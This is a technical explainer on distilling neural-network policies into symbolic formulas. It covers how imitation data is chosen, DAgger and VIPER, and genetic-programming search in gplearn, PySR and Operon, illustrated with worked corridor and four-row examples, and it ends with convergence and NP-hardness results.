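Suppose a cart drives laps around a square of corridors. Each side takes 50 steps. The cart observes how many steps remain before the bend, from 49 down to 0, and how many lanes it is from the middle of the corridor, up to five on either side. The teacher steers back if it is more than two lanes off. Otherwise it turns when no steps remain and drives ahead when some do. It always keeps to the middle, so its roll-outs contain 98% "ahead" and 2% "turn". Now compare three candidates that a search might have found so far:

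| Candidate | Agreement on uniform random inputs | Agreement on the teacher's states | Agreement on the candidate's own states (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always ahead | 45% | 98% | 5% |
| B: steer back if more than two lanes off, otherwise ahead | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| C: turn if two steps or fewer remain, otherwise ahead | 44% | 96% | 98% |

A and B tie on the teacher's states, and a complexity penalty would choose A because it is a single constant. But A hits the wall at the first bend and stays there for the remaining 951 steps, at each of which the teacher would turn. All of A's errors on the teacher's states fall in the 2% where an error ends the run. B scores best by a wide margin on random inputs because more than half of them place the cart far from the middle, where the teacher never goes, but it crashes at the same bend as A. Only C completes its laps. It turns two steps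 early and ends up two lanes off the middle, which is harmless.

The full rule would score best in all three columns. But a search that finds it at all gets there through rough candidates like these, and the choice of inputs determines which candidates survive.

Random inputs are easy to generate and cover the whole range, but many of them may never arise. For example, four of the grazer's eleven inputs show whether another agent is within seven cells, with one input for each direction. The simulation starts with 75 agents on a map of 4,624 cells. If the agents were evenly spread, each of these four inputs would be zero about nine times in ten, whereas a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is almost never zero.

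The teacher's roll-outs have realistic inputs, but agreement on them guarantees surprisingly little. Garrido-Merchán measures the disagreement $\epsilon$ as the share of the teacher's visits, with early visits counting more, on which the student would choose another action. The return is the total reward, with each step's reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ relative to the step before. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the student's return falls short of the deterministic teacher's by at most

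$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and a disagreement of 2%, this bound is $400R_{\max}$. No two policies can differ by more than $200R_{\max}$ in this setting, so the bound gives no information about a student with 98% agreement. Garrido-Merchán gets a much tighter bound by weighting each disagreement by how much better the teacher's action is in that state. On a small task with a key and a door, it was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

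The same idea can improve the loss. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method that extracts decision trees from networks and concentrates on critical states, where one wrong action can forfeit all later reward. *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, gives the weight of a state as

$$w(x)=V(x)-\min_a Q(x,a)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward when the teacher acts from state $x$ onwards, and $Q(x,a)$ is the expected reward when action $a$ is taken first and the teacher acts afterwards. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in $x$. Suppose this loss is 1 on each of the cart's 49 straight steps and 50 at the bend. On the teacher's states, candidate A then has a weighted agreement of 49 out of 99, or 49%, and candidate C has 97 out of 99, or 98%. If the teacher provides no estimates of $Q$, VIPER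 uses the logarithms of the teacher's action probabilities instead, so states where all actions have similar probabilities get little weight.

VIPER trains decision trees, but a genetic search can multiply a candidate's errors by the same weights. However, weights can't make up for states missing from the teacher's data. If something pushes the cart four lanes off the middle, C keeps driving, and no weighting of the teacher's states would reveal this.

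### Scoring on the student's own states

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, adds the missing states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It works in rounds, like the procedure described earlier for Verma and colleagues' driving program. In each round, the student acts, the teacher labels the states the student reaches, and the next student has to fit all the rows collected so far.

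An early student may fail so quickly that it reaches few useful states, so the teacher can take over some of the actions. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the acting policy in round $k$ as

$$\pi_k=\beta_k\,T+(1-\beta_k)\,s_k$$

The teacher acts with probability $\beta_k$ and the student acts otherwise. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) stresses that this is not an average, although it looks like one. Averaging "steer left" and "steer right" would send a car straight into the obstacle that both actions avoid.

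In the corridor example, suppose the table holds 1,000 rows from the teacher and the first student is candidate A. Running A adds 49 rows labelled "ahead" and 951 labelled "turn". On the enlarged table, A's agreement drops from 98% to 51%, while C's is 98%, so the search is likely to discard A.

DAgger is common in robotics. *Athena-WBC* (2026) uses it to train a single student network to control a humanoid robot. The student moves the simulated robot, and the loss is the squared distance between the student's mean action and a teacher's. The teachers receive information from the simulator that the student doesn't, and a formula could learn from such a teacher in the same way.

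With genetic programming, each round requires a new search because the scores change with the table. DAgger's theory also offers less support here, because its guarantees assume that each round's fitting method is reliable in a specific sense. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* points out that no such method exists for decision trees, whose loss isn't convex, and the loss over expression trees isn't convex either. Plain DAgger also weights all errors equally. VIPER combines it with the weights described above, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that this gives significantly smaller trees.

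Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, applied DAgger to formulas for a simulated four-legged robot. They trained one teacher network for each of four gaits (walk, trot, pace and bound), each for about 205 hours of simulated time. Standard DAgger produced unstable gaits, so they let teacher and student alternate within each episode. The teacher acted at every $n$-th step and the student at all the others. They increased $n$ by one every four episodes, from 1, where the teacher took every step, to 8 in the last two episodes. The teacher's action was the target at every step, even when the student acted. The thirty episodes had 1,000 steps each, at 50 steps per second, for a total of ten minutes of simulated time.

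The formulas had an $R^2$ of between 0.66 and 0.73 on the fifth of the data that Acero and Li held back. Two kinds of model made of many small decision trees went through the same procedure and scored above 0.95. Without the teacher, the formulas kept the robot going for at most a couple of gait cycles, while the tree models completed the test episodes. Acero and Li note that no student had acted entirely alone during training, so some of the states in this test were new. The tree models had the same disadvantage, so the formulas probably failed because of their poor fit. Each search ran for only 20 iterations, and Acero and Li suggest that more might help but would take a lot of time.

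### Fresh inputs for the teacher to label

New rows can come from sources other than roll-outs. On a test problem with two parameters and a known solution, Makinen and colleagues replaced about 250 leftover points with about 2,000 fresh ones drawn from the same range as the original simulations. The search then recovered the known solution more reliably. In every experiment, the extra points also gave cleaner Pareto fronts (the lists of best expressions at each complexity).

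The method suits their problem well because they want a formula that holds over the whole range of two parameters, so points drawn from that range are the right inputs. A policy, however, only has to be right in the states it reaches, which may be a tiny part of its input range. Most new random points would put the cart far from the middle of the corridor, and adding thousands of them would favour candidate B. Fresh inputs for a policy therefore usually come from new roll-outs.

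### Smoother teachers

A short formula changes gently over most of its range, while a network's output can rise and fall steeply between neighbouring inputs. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, tested whether smoother networks make better teachers. Their networks don't control anything but predict a number from a row of data, such as a house price. They added one of two penalties to the usual squared error in the network's training:

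$$L_{\text{Jacobian}}=\mathrm{MSE}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|J_xf(x)\big\|_F^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{Lipschitz}}=\mathrm{MSE}+\lambda\sum_{l}\|W_l\|_2$$

The Jacobian $J_xf(x)$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to each input, and the first penalty is the sum of their squares, averaged over the training points. This penalty flattens the network near the data but does not constrain it elsewhere. In the second penalty, $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and its norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of these norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steep the network can be anywhere. $\lambda$ sets the strength of either penalty.

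Making the network smoother reduces its accuracy. On Californian house prices, the ordinary network had an $R^2$ of 0.77 and an average Jacobian norm of 35. A Jacobian penalty with $\lambda=0.3$ reduced the $R^2$ to 0.56 and the norm to 0.39.

In the main experiment, Dhar and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 20 datasets. In every trial they trained an ordinary teacher and the two smoother ones, and fitted formulas to the teachers' predictions. On average, the student's $R^2$ was 0.053 higher with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 higher with the Lipschitz penalty. (Their per-dataset results average slightly more, 0.059 and 0.039.) Both penalties helped on all 20 datasets, but unevenly. With the Jacobian penalty, three datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was only 0.028.

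The $R^2$ here probably measures how well the formula predicts the real data, not how well it imitates the teacher. The search fits formulas to the teacher's predictions, but Dhar and colleagues call the $R^2$ predictive accuracy and plot it on the same axis as the networks' own. They don't explicitly state which targets they used to compute it. If they used the real data, the study shows that smoother teachers lead to more useful formulas, but not whether those formulas imitate their teachers more closely.

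The search also ran for only 10 generations, with 1,000 expressions and the four arithmetic operators. Students of ordinary teachers had an $R^2$ below 0.5 on 15 of the 20 datasets. A longer search with more operators might have found formulas that matched those teachers better, making the penalties less useful. Dhar and colleagues repeated part of the work with PySR, a stronger search program. Smoother teachers again led to better formulas than a search on the raw data, but this result covers only the house prices.

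Their comparison may also favour the penalties. For each random seed, they tried eight values of $\lambda$ and kept the model that did best on the training data. If each value had its own genetic search, there were eight searches for a good formula with the smoother teachers and only one with the ordinary teacher. With searches this short, the extra attempts could produce some of the gain.

None of this helps directly with a network that already exists. Retraining it with a penalty produces a different, usually less accurate teacher for the formula to imitate. A penalty on slopes also works against policies that need to be steep, such as that of the cart's teacher, which has to switch from "ahead" to "turn" within a single step.

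## Selection, crossover, mutation and pruning

In each round of a genetic search, called a generation, the program builds new expressions out of the better-scoring ones.

A teacher with two inputs and four recorded rows is small enough to follow by hand:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Teacher's action | $x_1-x_2$ | $x_1+x_1$ | $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
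| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.4525 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 |

The candidates $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_1$ both have large errors on two of the four rows. The formula in the last column is off by only 0.1 on a single row, and all of its parts appear in those two candidates. The search only has to combine them, but it has to do so by trial and error.

gplearn's *Introduction to GP*, the guide to a Python library for genetic programming, describes the steps in order. The default settings given for it below come from gplearn's *API reference*. Sharan and colleagues imitated their congestion-control network with the same five operations: crossover, subtree mutation, point mutation, hoist mutation and plain copying.

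### Random trees

The program starts with 1,000 random trees and builds each one from the root down. The root is always an operator. With the "full" method, every node is an operator until the branch reaches a set depth, where the program puts an operand. With "grow", each node below the root can be an operator or an operand, so a branch can end early. By default, gplearn builds half the trees each way and draws a depth (the number of steps from the root to the furthest leaf) between 2 and 6 for each tree. If all operators take two arguments, a full tree of depth 2 has 7 nodes and one of depth 6 has 127.

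The candidate $x_1-x_2$ has depth 1, so only "grow" can produce it. If the program leaves out constants and picks with equal probability among the four arithmetic operators and the two variables, it draws this exact tree with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac16\times\tfrac16=\tfrac1{144}$. The 500 grown trees should include three or four copies of it, and about as many of $x_1+x_1$.

"Grow" works badly with many variables because most of the nodes it picks are operands, which end their branches immediately. With the 64 operands of the video-game policies and four operators, 89% of grown trees would have just three nodes. The gplearn documentation therefore suggests full trees, or a greater starting depth, for data with many variables.

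### Tournaments

The program chooses each parent in a separate tournament, drawing 20 expressions at random from the population and taking the fittest. An expression from the worse half of the population can win only if all 20 entrants come from that half, which happens about once in a million tournaments. With two entrants, it happens once in four. Large tournaments therefore make the search converge sooner but reduce variety in the population.

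Wang and colleagues choose parents by ranking instead of by tournament in the genetic search for their grazing agents. The program sorts its 384 formulas by fitness, keeps the best 128 as parents and drops the other 256.

With a size penalty of 0.001 per node, $x_1-x_2$ has a fitness of 0.4555, $x_1+x_1$ has 0.5055, and the single variable $x_1$ has 0.4535, where lower is better. The loss is the same for $x_1$ and $x_1-x_2$, because subtracting $x_2$ corrects the error at (0,1) but creates an equal one at (1,1). In a tournament between the two, $x_1$ wins because it is smaller, and the search loses a copy of the "$-x_2$" that the good formula needs. Selection acts on whole expressions, so a useful part doesn't improve fitness until the rest of the formula works with it.

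### Crossover

Crossover takes two tournaments, one for a parent and one for a donor. The program picks a random subtree of the parent and replaces it with a copy of a random subtree of the donor. Let the parent be $x_1-x_2$ and the donor $x_1+x_1$. Each has three nodes, and every node is the top of a subtree, so there are nine combinations:

| Part of the parent that goes | $x_1+x_1$ takes its place | $x_1$ takes its place (two of the donor's leaves) |
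|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | $x_1+x_1$, loss 0.5025 | $x_1$, loss 0.4525 |
| $x_1$ | $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$, loss 0.0025 | $x_1-x_2$, loss 0.4525 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1-(x_1+x_1)$, loss 3.3525 | $x_1-x_1$, loss 1.4025 |

If all nodes are equally likely to be chosen, one crossover in nine gives the good formula, four leave the loss unchanged, and four make it worse. The same piece, $x_1+x_1$, nearly solves the problem in one place and gives the worst result in the other. Crossover is still much more likely to succeed here than drawing a formula at random, because it starts from parts that have already done fairly well.

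By default, gplearn makes 90% of each new generation by crossover. But crossover can only rearrange what the population already contains, so it can't bring back $x_2$ if that variable has disappeared from every expression.

### Mutation and copying

Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree with a new random one. It can restore a lost variable or operator, or build the good formula directly by replacing the first leaf of $x_1-x_2$ with $x_1+x_1$. Most random subtrees do harm, though. Replacing the same leaf with $x_2\times x_2$ gives an expression that is 0 on all four rows, with a loss of 1.4025. Replacing a larger subtree also discards more working material.

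Point mutation changes single nodes and keeps the shape of the tree. It replaces an operand with another operand, or an operator with another that takes the same number of arguments. In gplearn each node changes with a probability of 5%, so a tree of five nodes stays unchanged 77% of the time. Changing one node can greatly lower or raise the loss. For example, changing the multiplication in $(x_1\times x_1)-x_2$ to an addition lowers the loss from 0.4525 to 0.0025. Changing the minus in the resulting formula to a plus raises the loss to 2.0025.

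Hoist mutation only removes material, so it is covered below with the remedies for bloat. By default, subtree, point and hoist mutation each produce 1% of a generation, and another 7% are unchanged copies of tournament winners.

A copy adds nothing new, but it preserves a good expression that crossover would probably break up. Copying can still miss the best expression. The fittest of 1,000 expressions enters about 2% of tournaments of 20, so the chance that none of about 70 copies is of that expression is roughly one in four. Wang and colleagues avoid losing the best formula so far by storing it outside the population.

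### Bloat

Suppose that crossover attaches a useless term to the good formula:

$$\big((x_1+x_1)-x_2\big)+(x_1-x_1)$$

The outputs and the loss stay the same, but the size goes from 5 nodes to 9. If fitness is the loss alone, both versions are equally likely to be selected. There are many more long ways to write a function than short ones, so random variation keeps producing the long versions. Over many generations the expressions grow with little or no improvement in fitness, which is called bloat. Every extra node adds computing time on every row of the table and makes the final formula harder to read.

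A size penalty separates the two expressions. At 0.001 per node the short one has a fitness of $0.0025+0.005=0.0075$ and the long one $0.0025+0.009=0.0115$, so the short one wins whenever they meet in a tournament. The right penalty is a matter of judgement. Above 0.1125 per node the single variable $x_1$ would beat the good formula, although its loss is 181 times as high. There is also an exact copy of this teacher:

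$$x_1\times(1.9+0.1\times x_2)-x_2$$

The exact formula has no error, but a penalty of 0.001 for each of its nine nodes gives it a fitness of 0.009, so the approximate formula scores better.

The penalty also depends on the units of the action. If someone recorded the same actions as numbers ten times as large, the squared errors would be a hundred times as large and a penalty of 0.001 would hardly matter. In a worked example with a simple known equation, gplearn raises the penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 to keep the solutions small. It can also reset the penalty in every generation to

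$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(l,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(l)}$$

where $l$ is the size of an expression and $f$ its fitness. This is the slope of the straight line that best fits the population when one plots fitness against size. If higher fitness is better, the penalty for a node then equals the average gain that goes with one.

The penalty applies only during the search. At the end, gplearn picks the winner by loss alone, so the expressions with five and nine nodes tie again. If both survive to the last generation, gplearn may return the bloated one.

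Hard limits are a simpler way to control formula size. Makinen and colleagues fitted formulas to their networks with Operon, another genetic search program, and allowed at most 25 nodes and a depth of 10. The node limit is the more restrictive of the two, since a full binary tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes. Among trees within the node limit, the depth limit excludes only the most lopsided, such as a chain of twelve additions. In gplearn, the depth range of 2 to 6 applies only to the first generation, and later trees can be deeper.

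### Cutting expressions back

Hoist mutation creates shorter expressions, whereas penalties and limits only affect which of the expressions already produced by variation are kept. The program picks a random subtree, then a random subtree within it, and replaces the outer one with the inner one. If it picks the whole nine-node expression and then the part $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$, that part becomes the new tree, which no longer contains the useless term.

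If every node is equally likely, only one hoist in 81 makes this cut. At gplearn's default rate of about ten hoists per generation, this cut would take about eight generations on average, even if every parent were this expression. Other cuts do damage, and later tournaments have to separate them from the good ones. If the program picks $x_1-x_1$ and replaces it with one $x_1$, the expression becomes $(x_1+x_1-x_2)+x_1$ and the loss rises to 0.5525. If it picks the whole tree and then the leaf $x_2$, the formula becomes $x_2$, with a loss of 1.9025.

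Wang and colleagues prune more safely, deleting only tokens that their program didn't use to calculate the output. They write each formula as a sequence of tokens with each operator before its operands, so $x_1-x_2$ becomes "− x1 x2". In "− x1 x2 x1", the expression is complete after three tokens, so the fourth is unused. The program adds every new formula to the population twice, once as it is and once with the unused tokens removed. These 256 new entries and the 128 parents make up the next population of 384. The untrimmed copy keeps spare tokens that a later mutation could bring into use. This pruning probably wouldn't remove a term such as $x_1-x_1$, because the program uses those tokens even though the result is zero.

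Algebraic simplification would remove it. Replacing $x-x$ with 0 and then dropping the zero from the sum reduces the nine nodes to five without changing any output. Some simplification rules are unsafe with protected operators. In gplearn, $x\div x$ is 1 everywhere, including at 0, but the protected reciprocal of 0 is 0. The product $x\times\mathrm{inv}(x)$ therefore equals 0 at $x=0$, and replacing it with 1 would change the formula's output on two of the four rows for either variable.

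The congestion-control rules have a further layer of pruning, which works on conditions. Sharan and colleagues begin with a single unfinished leaf and take one unfinished leaf at a time. The program selects the recorded rows that satisfy all the conditions above the leaf. If the teacher's actions on those rows hardly vary, the leaf gets their mean. If they do vary and the tree isn't too deep yet, the program usually splits the leaf with a randomly guessed condition, and otherwise gives it a default action, on the assumption that the variation is noise. At the depth limit it chooses at random among three moves. It can run the genetic search on the leaf's rows, assign the default action, or go back up the path to the root, delete a subtree there and start it afresh with a new condition. (In the pseudocode that accompanies this description, an error in the order of the tests means that the program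 never assigns the default action.)

The program deletes the subtree without first checking whether it is useful. A hoisted expression, by contrast, has to win a tournament before it can produce offspring. But deleting a whole branch lets the program escape a bad early split, which trimming the leaves would not fix.

### Tuning the constants

The good formula can be better still. Write it as $p\times x_1-x_2$, which also has five nodes, and its loss is

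$$\mathrm{MSE}(p)=\frac{(1.9-p)^2+(2-p)^2}{4}$$

At $p=2$ this is 0.0025, as before. The minimum is at $p=1.95$, halfway between the two targets, where the loss is 0.00125.

A search that sets constants at random will rarely reveal that this form is any good. By default, gplearn draws constants between −1 and 1. The best value in that range, $p=1$, gives a loss of 0.4525, no better than the three-node formula $x_1-x_2$. The average loss over the range is 2.07, and about seven draws in ten do worse than a formula that always returns the mean action, 0.475. The form that could reach a loss of 0.00125 therefore loses its first tournament and disappears, and the search keeps no record that only the constant was wrong. The gplearn documentation recommends choosing a range of constants that suits the target, or rescaling the data.

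Small random mutations change a constant slowly. In PySR, the search program on which Tan and colleagues built their package, the default settings let such a mutation multiply or divide a constant by at most about 1.13, according to PySR's *API Reference*. Getting from 0.1 to 1.95 takes at least 25 of these mutations, all in the right direction, and the expression has to survive in the population throughout.

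Numerical optimisation solves the problem in a few steps from any starting point, because the loss is a parabola in $p$ and the method follows its slope to the bottom. Makinen and colleagues allow Operon ten such steps for every candidate, so selection compares forms whose constants are already roughly fitted. Each step requires another pass over the recorded rows, so the search tries fewer forms in the same time. To save computation, PySR optimises an expression's constants with a probability of only 14% in each iteration. When it does, it takes up to eight steps and repeats the attempt from two other starting points. The extra starts help when the loss has several local minima, as it does for the $p$ in $\sin(px)$.

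### PySR's populations and its list of best expressions

The default search in PySR runs 31 populations of 27 expressions each instead of one large population. Tan and colleagues summarise the loop:

1. Within one population, the program holds a tournament. The fittest entrant wins with a set probability, and otherwise the next fittest gets the same chance, and so on down the ranking.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, or crosses it with the next fittest expression. It may keep a mutant that is worse than its parent, with some probability.
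3. After a set number of tournaments, it simplifies expressions, turning $x+x+x$ into $3\times x$ for example, and optimises constants.
4. From time to time, expressions migrate between populations.
5. In each iteration it updates a list of the best expression found at each size. The Pareto front comes from this list.

Tan and colleagues say a tournament usually has two entrants, but PySR currently defaults to 15 and gives the fittest entrant a 98.2% chance of winning. Each population has 27 expressions, so the best one is chosen as the parent more than half the time. A population can therefore settle quickly on one kind of formula, although the 31 populations may settle on different kinds.

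Migration keeps the populations loosely connected. In each iteration, entries from the shared list of best expressions replace about 6% of a population, or one or two members. Direct exchange between populations is about 170 times rarer, so a good formula spreads mainly through the shared list.

PySR relies mostly on mutation, whereas gplearn relies mostly on crossover. Only 2.6% of new expressions in PySR come from crossover. Half of its mutations are rotations, which change how two neighbouring operators are nested but keep the operands in order. For example, a rotation turns $(x_1-x_2)\times x_1$ into $x_1-(x_2\times x_1)$. Another 29% of mutations add a node and 10% delete one. About one in 17,000 replaces the whole expression with a newly drawn one. PySR makes a great many of these mostly small changes. According to PySR, 40 iterations involve hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations,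 whereas a default gplearn run produces 20,000 expressions.

By default, PySR penalizes expressions in tournaments according to how common their size is among the expressions it has produced, rather than applying a fixed penalty per node. If nine-node expressions start to outnumber the others, their penalty grows. This keeps the search working on short and long formulas at the same time, up to a limit of 30 nodes.

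PySR's default batching needs care when the teacher is a policy. If the table has more than 1,000 rows, PySR compares expressions on small random batches during evolution and uses the full table only for its list of the best expressions. A batch has 128 rows for tables of up to 5,000 rows. In the corridor example, the teacher turns in 2% of its steps, so about one batch in 13 would contain no turns, and the formula "always ahead" would get a perfect score on that batch.

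| | gplearn | PySR | Operon, as Makinen and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | Random draws from −1 to 1 | Small mutations and occasional optimisation | Up to ten optimisation steps for every candidate |
| Control of size | 0.001 per node | Handicap for common sizes, at most 30 nodes | At most 25 nodes and a depth of 10 |
| Length of a run | 20 generations | 100 iterations | 120 seconds per output |
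| Result | The expression with the lowest loss in the last generation | Pareto front | Pareto front |

### Choosing one formula from the front

A Pareto front leaves open which of its expressions to use. PySR computes a score for each entry $j$ by comparing it with the next simpler one:

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

The score is high where a small increase in size brings a large proportional drop in the loss. Without constants, the worked example gives:

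| Expression | Nodes | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.4525 | |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 3 | 0.4525 | 0 |
| $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$ | 5 | 0.0025 | 2.6 |

The loss falls by a factor of 181 between three nodes and five. The natural logarithm of 181 is 5.2, and dividing it by the two extra nodes gives a score of 2.6. If the program drops $x_1-x_2$ from the list because it only ties with $x_1$, the same fall is spread over four nodes and the score is 1.3. The score also depends on the choice of loss. Tan and colleagues describe the score in terms of mean absolute error, although PySR's default loss is squared error. With absolute errors, the step from three to five nodes would score 1.5.

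The score uses only the ratio of two losses, so it doesn't depend on the units of the action, as a fixed penalty per node does. But the choice of operators affects the score by changing the node count. Tan and colleagues' package leaves out subtraction by default, so $x_1-x_2$ has to be written as $x_1+(-1)\times x_2$, which has five nodes instead of three. The package also counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes, so adding one must reduce the loss more to get the same score.

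By default, PySR returns the expression with the highest score among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list. The loss limit keeps it from choosing an inaccurate formula that scores highly because it greatly improves on a worse one. In the table above, the cut-off is 0.00375, and only the last formula qualifies.

The rule works less well with a deterministic teacher, because its outputs contain no noise to keep the loss above zero. If the search finds the exact nine-node formula, with a loss of zero apart from rounding, then 1.5 times the lowest loss is also practically zero and every shorter formula fails the test. The score also favors the exact formula, because the logarithm grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. Someone who wants a short approximation may have to choose one from the list by hand.

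Tan and colleagues ran into a related problem when they fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model doing arithmetic. For the product of two three-digit numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, the correct formula $x_0x_1$ was on the front, but the score preferred

$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

They take such extra terms as a sign of systematic errors in the model. That may be right, but the fraction is tiny for most values of $x_0$ and large only where $\sin x_0$ is close to 0.053. The sine changes irregularly from one whole number to the next, so the term could equally be a chance fit to a few bad answers.

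Selection by description length measures accuracy and simplicity together by counting the bits needed to write down an expression, its constants and its remaining errors. It chooses the expression with the smallest total. Makinen and colleagues use a version of this for Operon's results. Their version penalizes formulas that fit poorly, are complex, or have many constants or constants that need fine tuning.

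In the worked example, the formulas $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$ and $1.95\times x_1-x_2$ both have five nodes, but the second contains a tuned constant. Writing a number between 0 and 4 to the nearest 0.05 takes about six bits. Suppose the teacher's outputs are uncertain by 0.1 and errors follow a bell curve of that width. Using 1.95 then saves only 0.4 bits in describing the errors, less than the constant takes to write. If the uncertainty is 0.01, it saves 36 bits, so the total description is shorter with the constant. PySR's score would rank the formula with 1.95 higher in both cases, since it has the lower loss at the same size.

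Makinen and colleagues can get this uncertainty from the disagreement among the networks in their ensemble. A single deterministic network doesn't provide one, so the user has to choose how much error to accept, much as they would have to choose a penalty per node.

They also tried selecting formulas by how well they serve their purpose. The coordinates that their networks compute should have independent effects on the data, so this criterion puts each candidate formula in the network's place, one coordinate at a time, and picks the one that disturbs this independence least. It ignores length, yet it usually gave better coordinates than selecting by description length did. Under either criterion, a final pruning step removes terms that the chosen formula doesn't need.

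## When the search converges

A genetic search has no natural end. The program stops after a set number of generations or seconds, and someone then has to judge whether the search has converged. That can mean four different things:

1. The population has become alike, so most expressions are copies or near copies of one another.
2. The best loss has stopped falling.
3. The search has found the best expression in the permitted set, the one with the lowest loss on the recorded inputs.
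4. The student expression equals the teacher on all inputs.

None of these guarantees the next. In the worked example, the small teacher's actions are 0, 1.9, −1 and 1 at the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Suppose all 1,000 expressions in the population have become $x_1-x_2$, with a loss of 0.4525. The population can't get any more uniform, but a single subtree mutation that replaces $x_1$ with $x_1+x_1$ would still cut the loss to 0.0025.

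Suppose the search finds $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$, and the loss stays at 0.0025 for the rest of the run. If the permitted formulas can have nine nodes and use the constants 1.9 and 0.1, they include the exact formula $x_1\times(1.9+0.1\times x_2)-x_2$, which the search did not find.

No expression with at most five nodes and no constants fits better than $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$. On these four rows, such expressions give only whole numbers and halves, so none comes closer to 1.9 than 2 does. The search has found the best expression in the set, but it still differs from the teacher at (1,0).

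A formula with zero loss can still differ from the network, because the loss covers only the recorded inputs. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018), a survey of the theory, describes a case in which the target is true only when all $n$ of its Boolean variables are true, and the program scores candidates on a random sample of rows. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the target is almost certainly false on every row. A formula that checks only 15 of the variables is true on one random row in 32,768, so it will usually be false on all 1,000 rows as well. The search then stops with a perfect score and 35 variables missing. This hardly matters on random inputs, but it would matter a great deal for a policy that mostly encounters states where most of the variables are true.

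### The limit argument

Under certain conditions, a search that runs forever is sure to find the best expression. The program must always keep the best expression so far, tree size must have a limit, and constants must come from a finite set. The permitted set is then finite, so it has a best expression. Suppose also that every generation produces this expression with probability at least $\varepsilon$, whatever the current population looks like. The chance of missing it in one generation is at most $1-\varepsilon$, and the chance of missing it for $t$ generations in a row is at most

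$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

This tends to 0 as $t$ grows, and the program can't lose the expression once it has found it.

A simple way to satisfy the condition on $\varepsilon$ is to replace one member of the population in each generation with a tree drawn uniformly at random. If the set contains $10^{17}$ trees, $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-17}$, and the bound falls to one half only after $6.9\times10^{16}$ generations. At a million generations per second, that takes about 2,200 years. The wait is shorter when many trees represent the same function, but if there were 50 trees for each function, roughly the ratio Kronberger and colleagues found among small expressions, it would still be 44 years.

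Searching this way is impractical for longer formulas. The longest formula in AI Feynman, a benchmark of physics equations, has an expression tree with 40 nodes. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), there are about $1.4\times10^{32}$ ways to fill in that tree's operators and variables without changing its shape.

The limit argument does not rely on selection or crossover. It applies equally to random sampling that keeps the best formula found, so it gives no reason to prefer genetic programming. Genetic programming can be much faster because it builds on partial successes, but how much faster depends on the problem.

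To converge, however, the search must keep the best expression it has found. In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Rudolph proved that the standard genetic algorithm, which uses mutation, crossover and selection in proportion to fitness, never converges to the optimum, whatever the starting population, crossover operator or function to optimise. Mutation can eventually turn any population into any other, so the algorithm keeps finding the optimum and losing it again. Variants that always keep the best solution do converge.

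*Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* extends the negative result to algorithms that rescale fitness and change their mutation and crossover rates on a fixed schedule, provided the mutation rate stays above some positive level. But some other searches can converge without keeping their best solution, and Rudolph's *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies* gives sufficient conditions for this.

Rudolph's positive result also applies to expression trees. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which a search that keeps its best solution converges in any kind of search space. Of the programs described above, PySR keeps its best expressions, but gplearn may lose them.

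### NP-hardness

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that no algorithm can solve every symbolic regression problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that symbolic regression includes another hard problem, unbounded subset sum, which is to decide whether numbers from a given list of whole numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up to a given target.

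One example of a subset sum problem is to reach 44 by adding the numbers 6, 9 and 20, each used any number of times. Virgolin and Pissis would turn this into a table with one row, where $x_1=6$, $x_2=9$, $x_3=20$ and the output is 44, and allow only addition. The formula $x_1+x_1+x_1+x_1+x_3$ has zero loss because $6+6+6+6+20=44$. If the target were 43, no formula would have zero loss, because no sum of these numbers equals 43. A fast method for symbolic regression would therefore also solve every subset sum problem quickly.

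If constants were allowed, the constant 43 alone would fit that row. Virgolin and Pissis rule this out with a second row in which all inputs and the output are 0, so any constant added to the formula must be 0.

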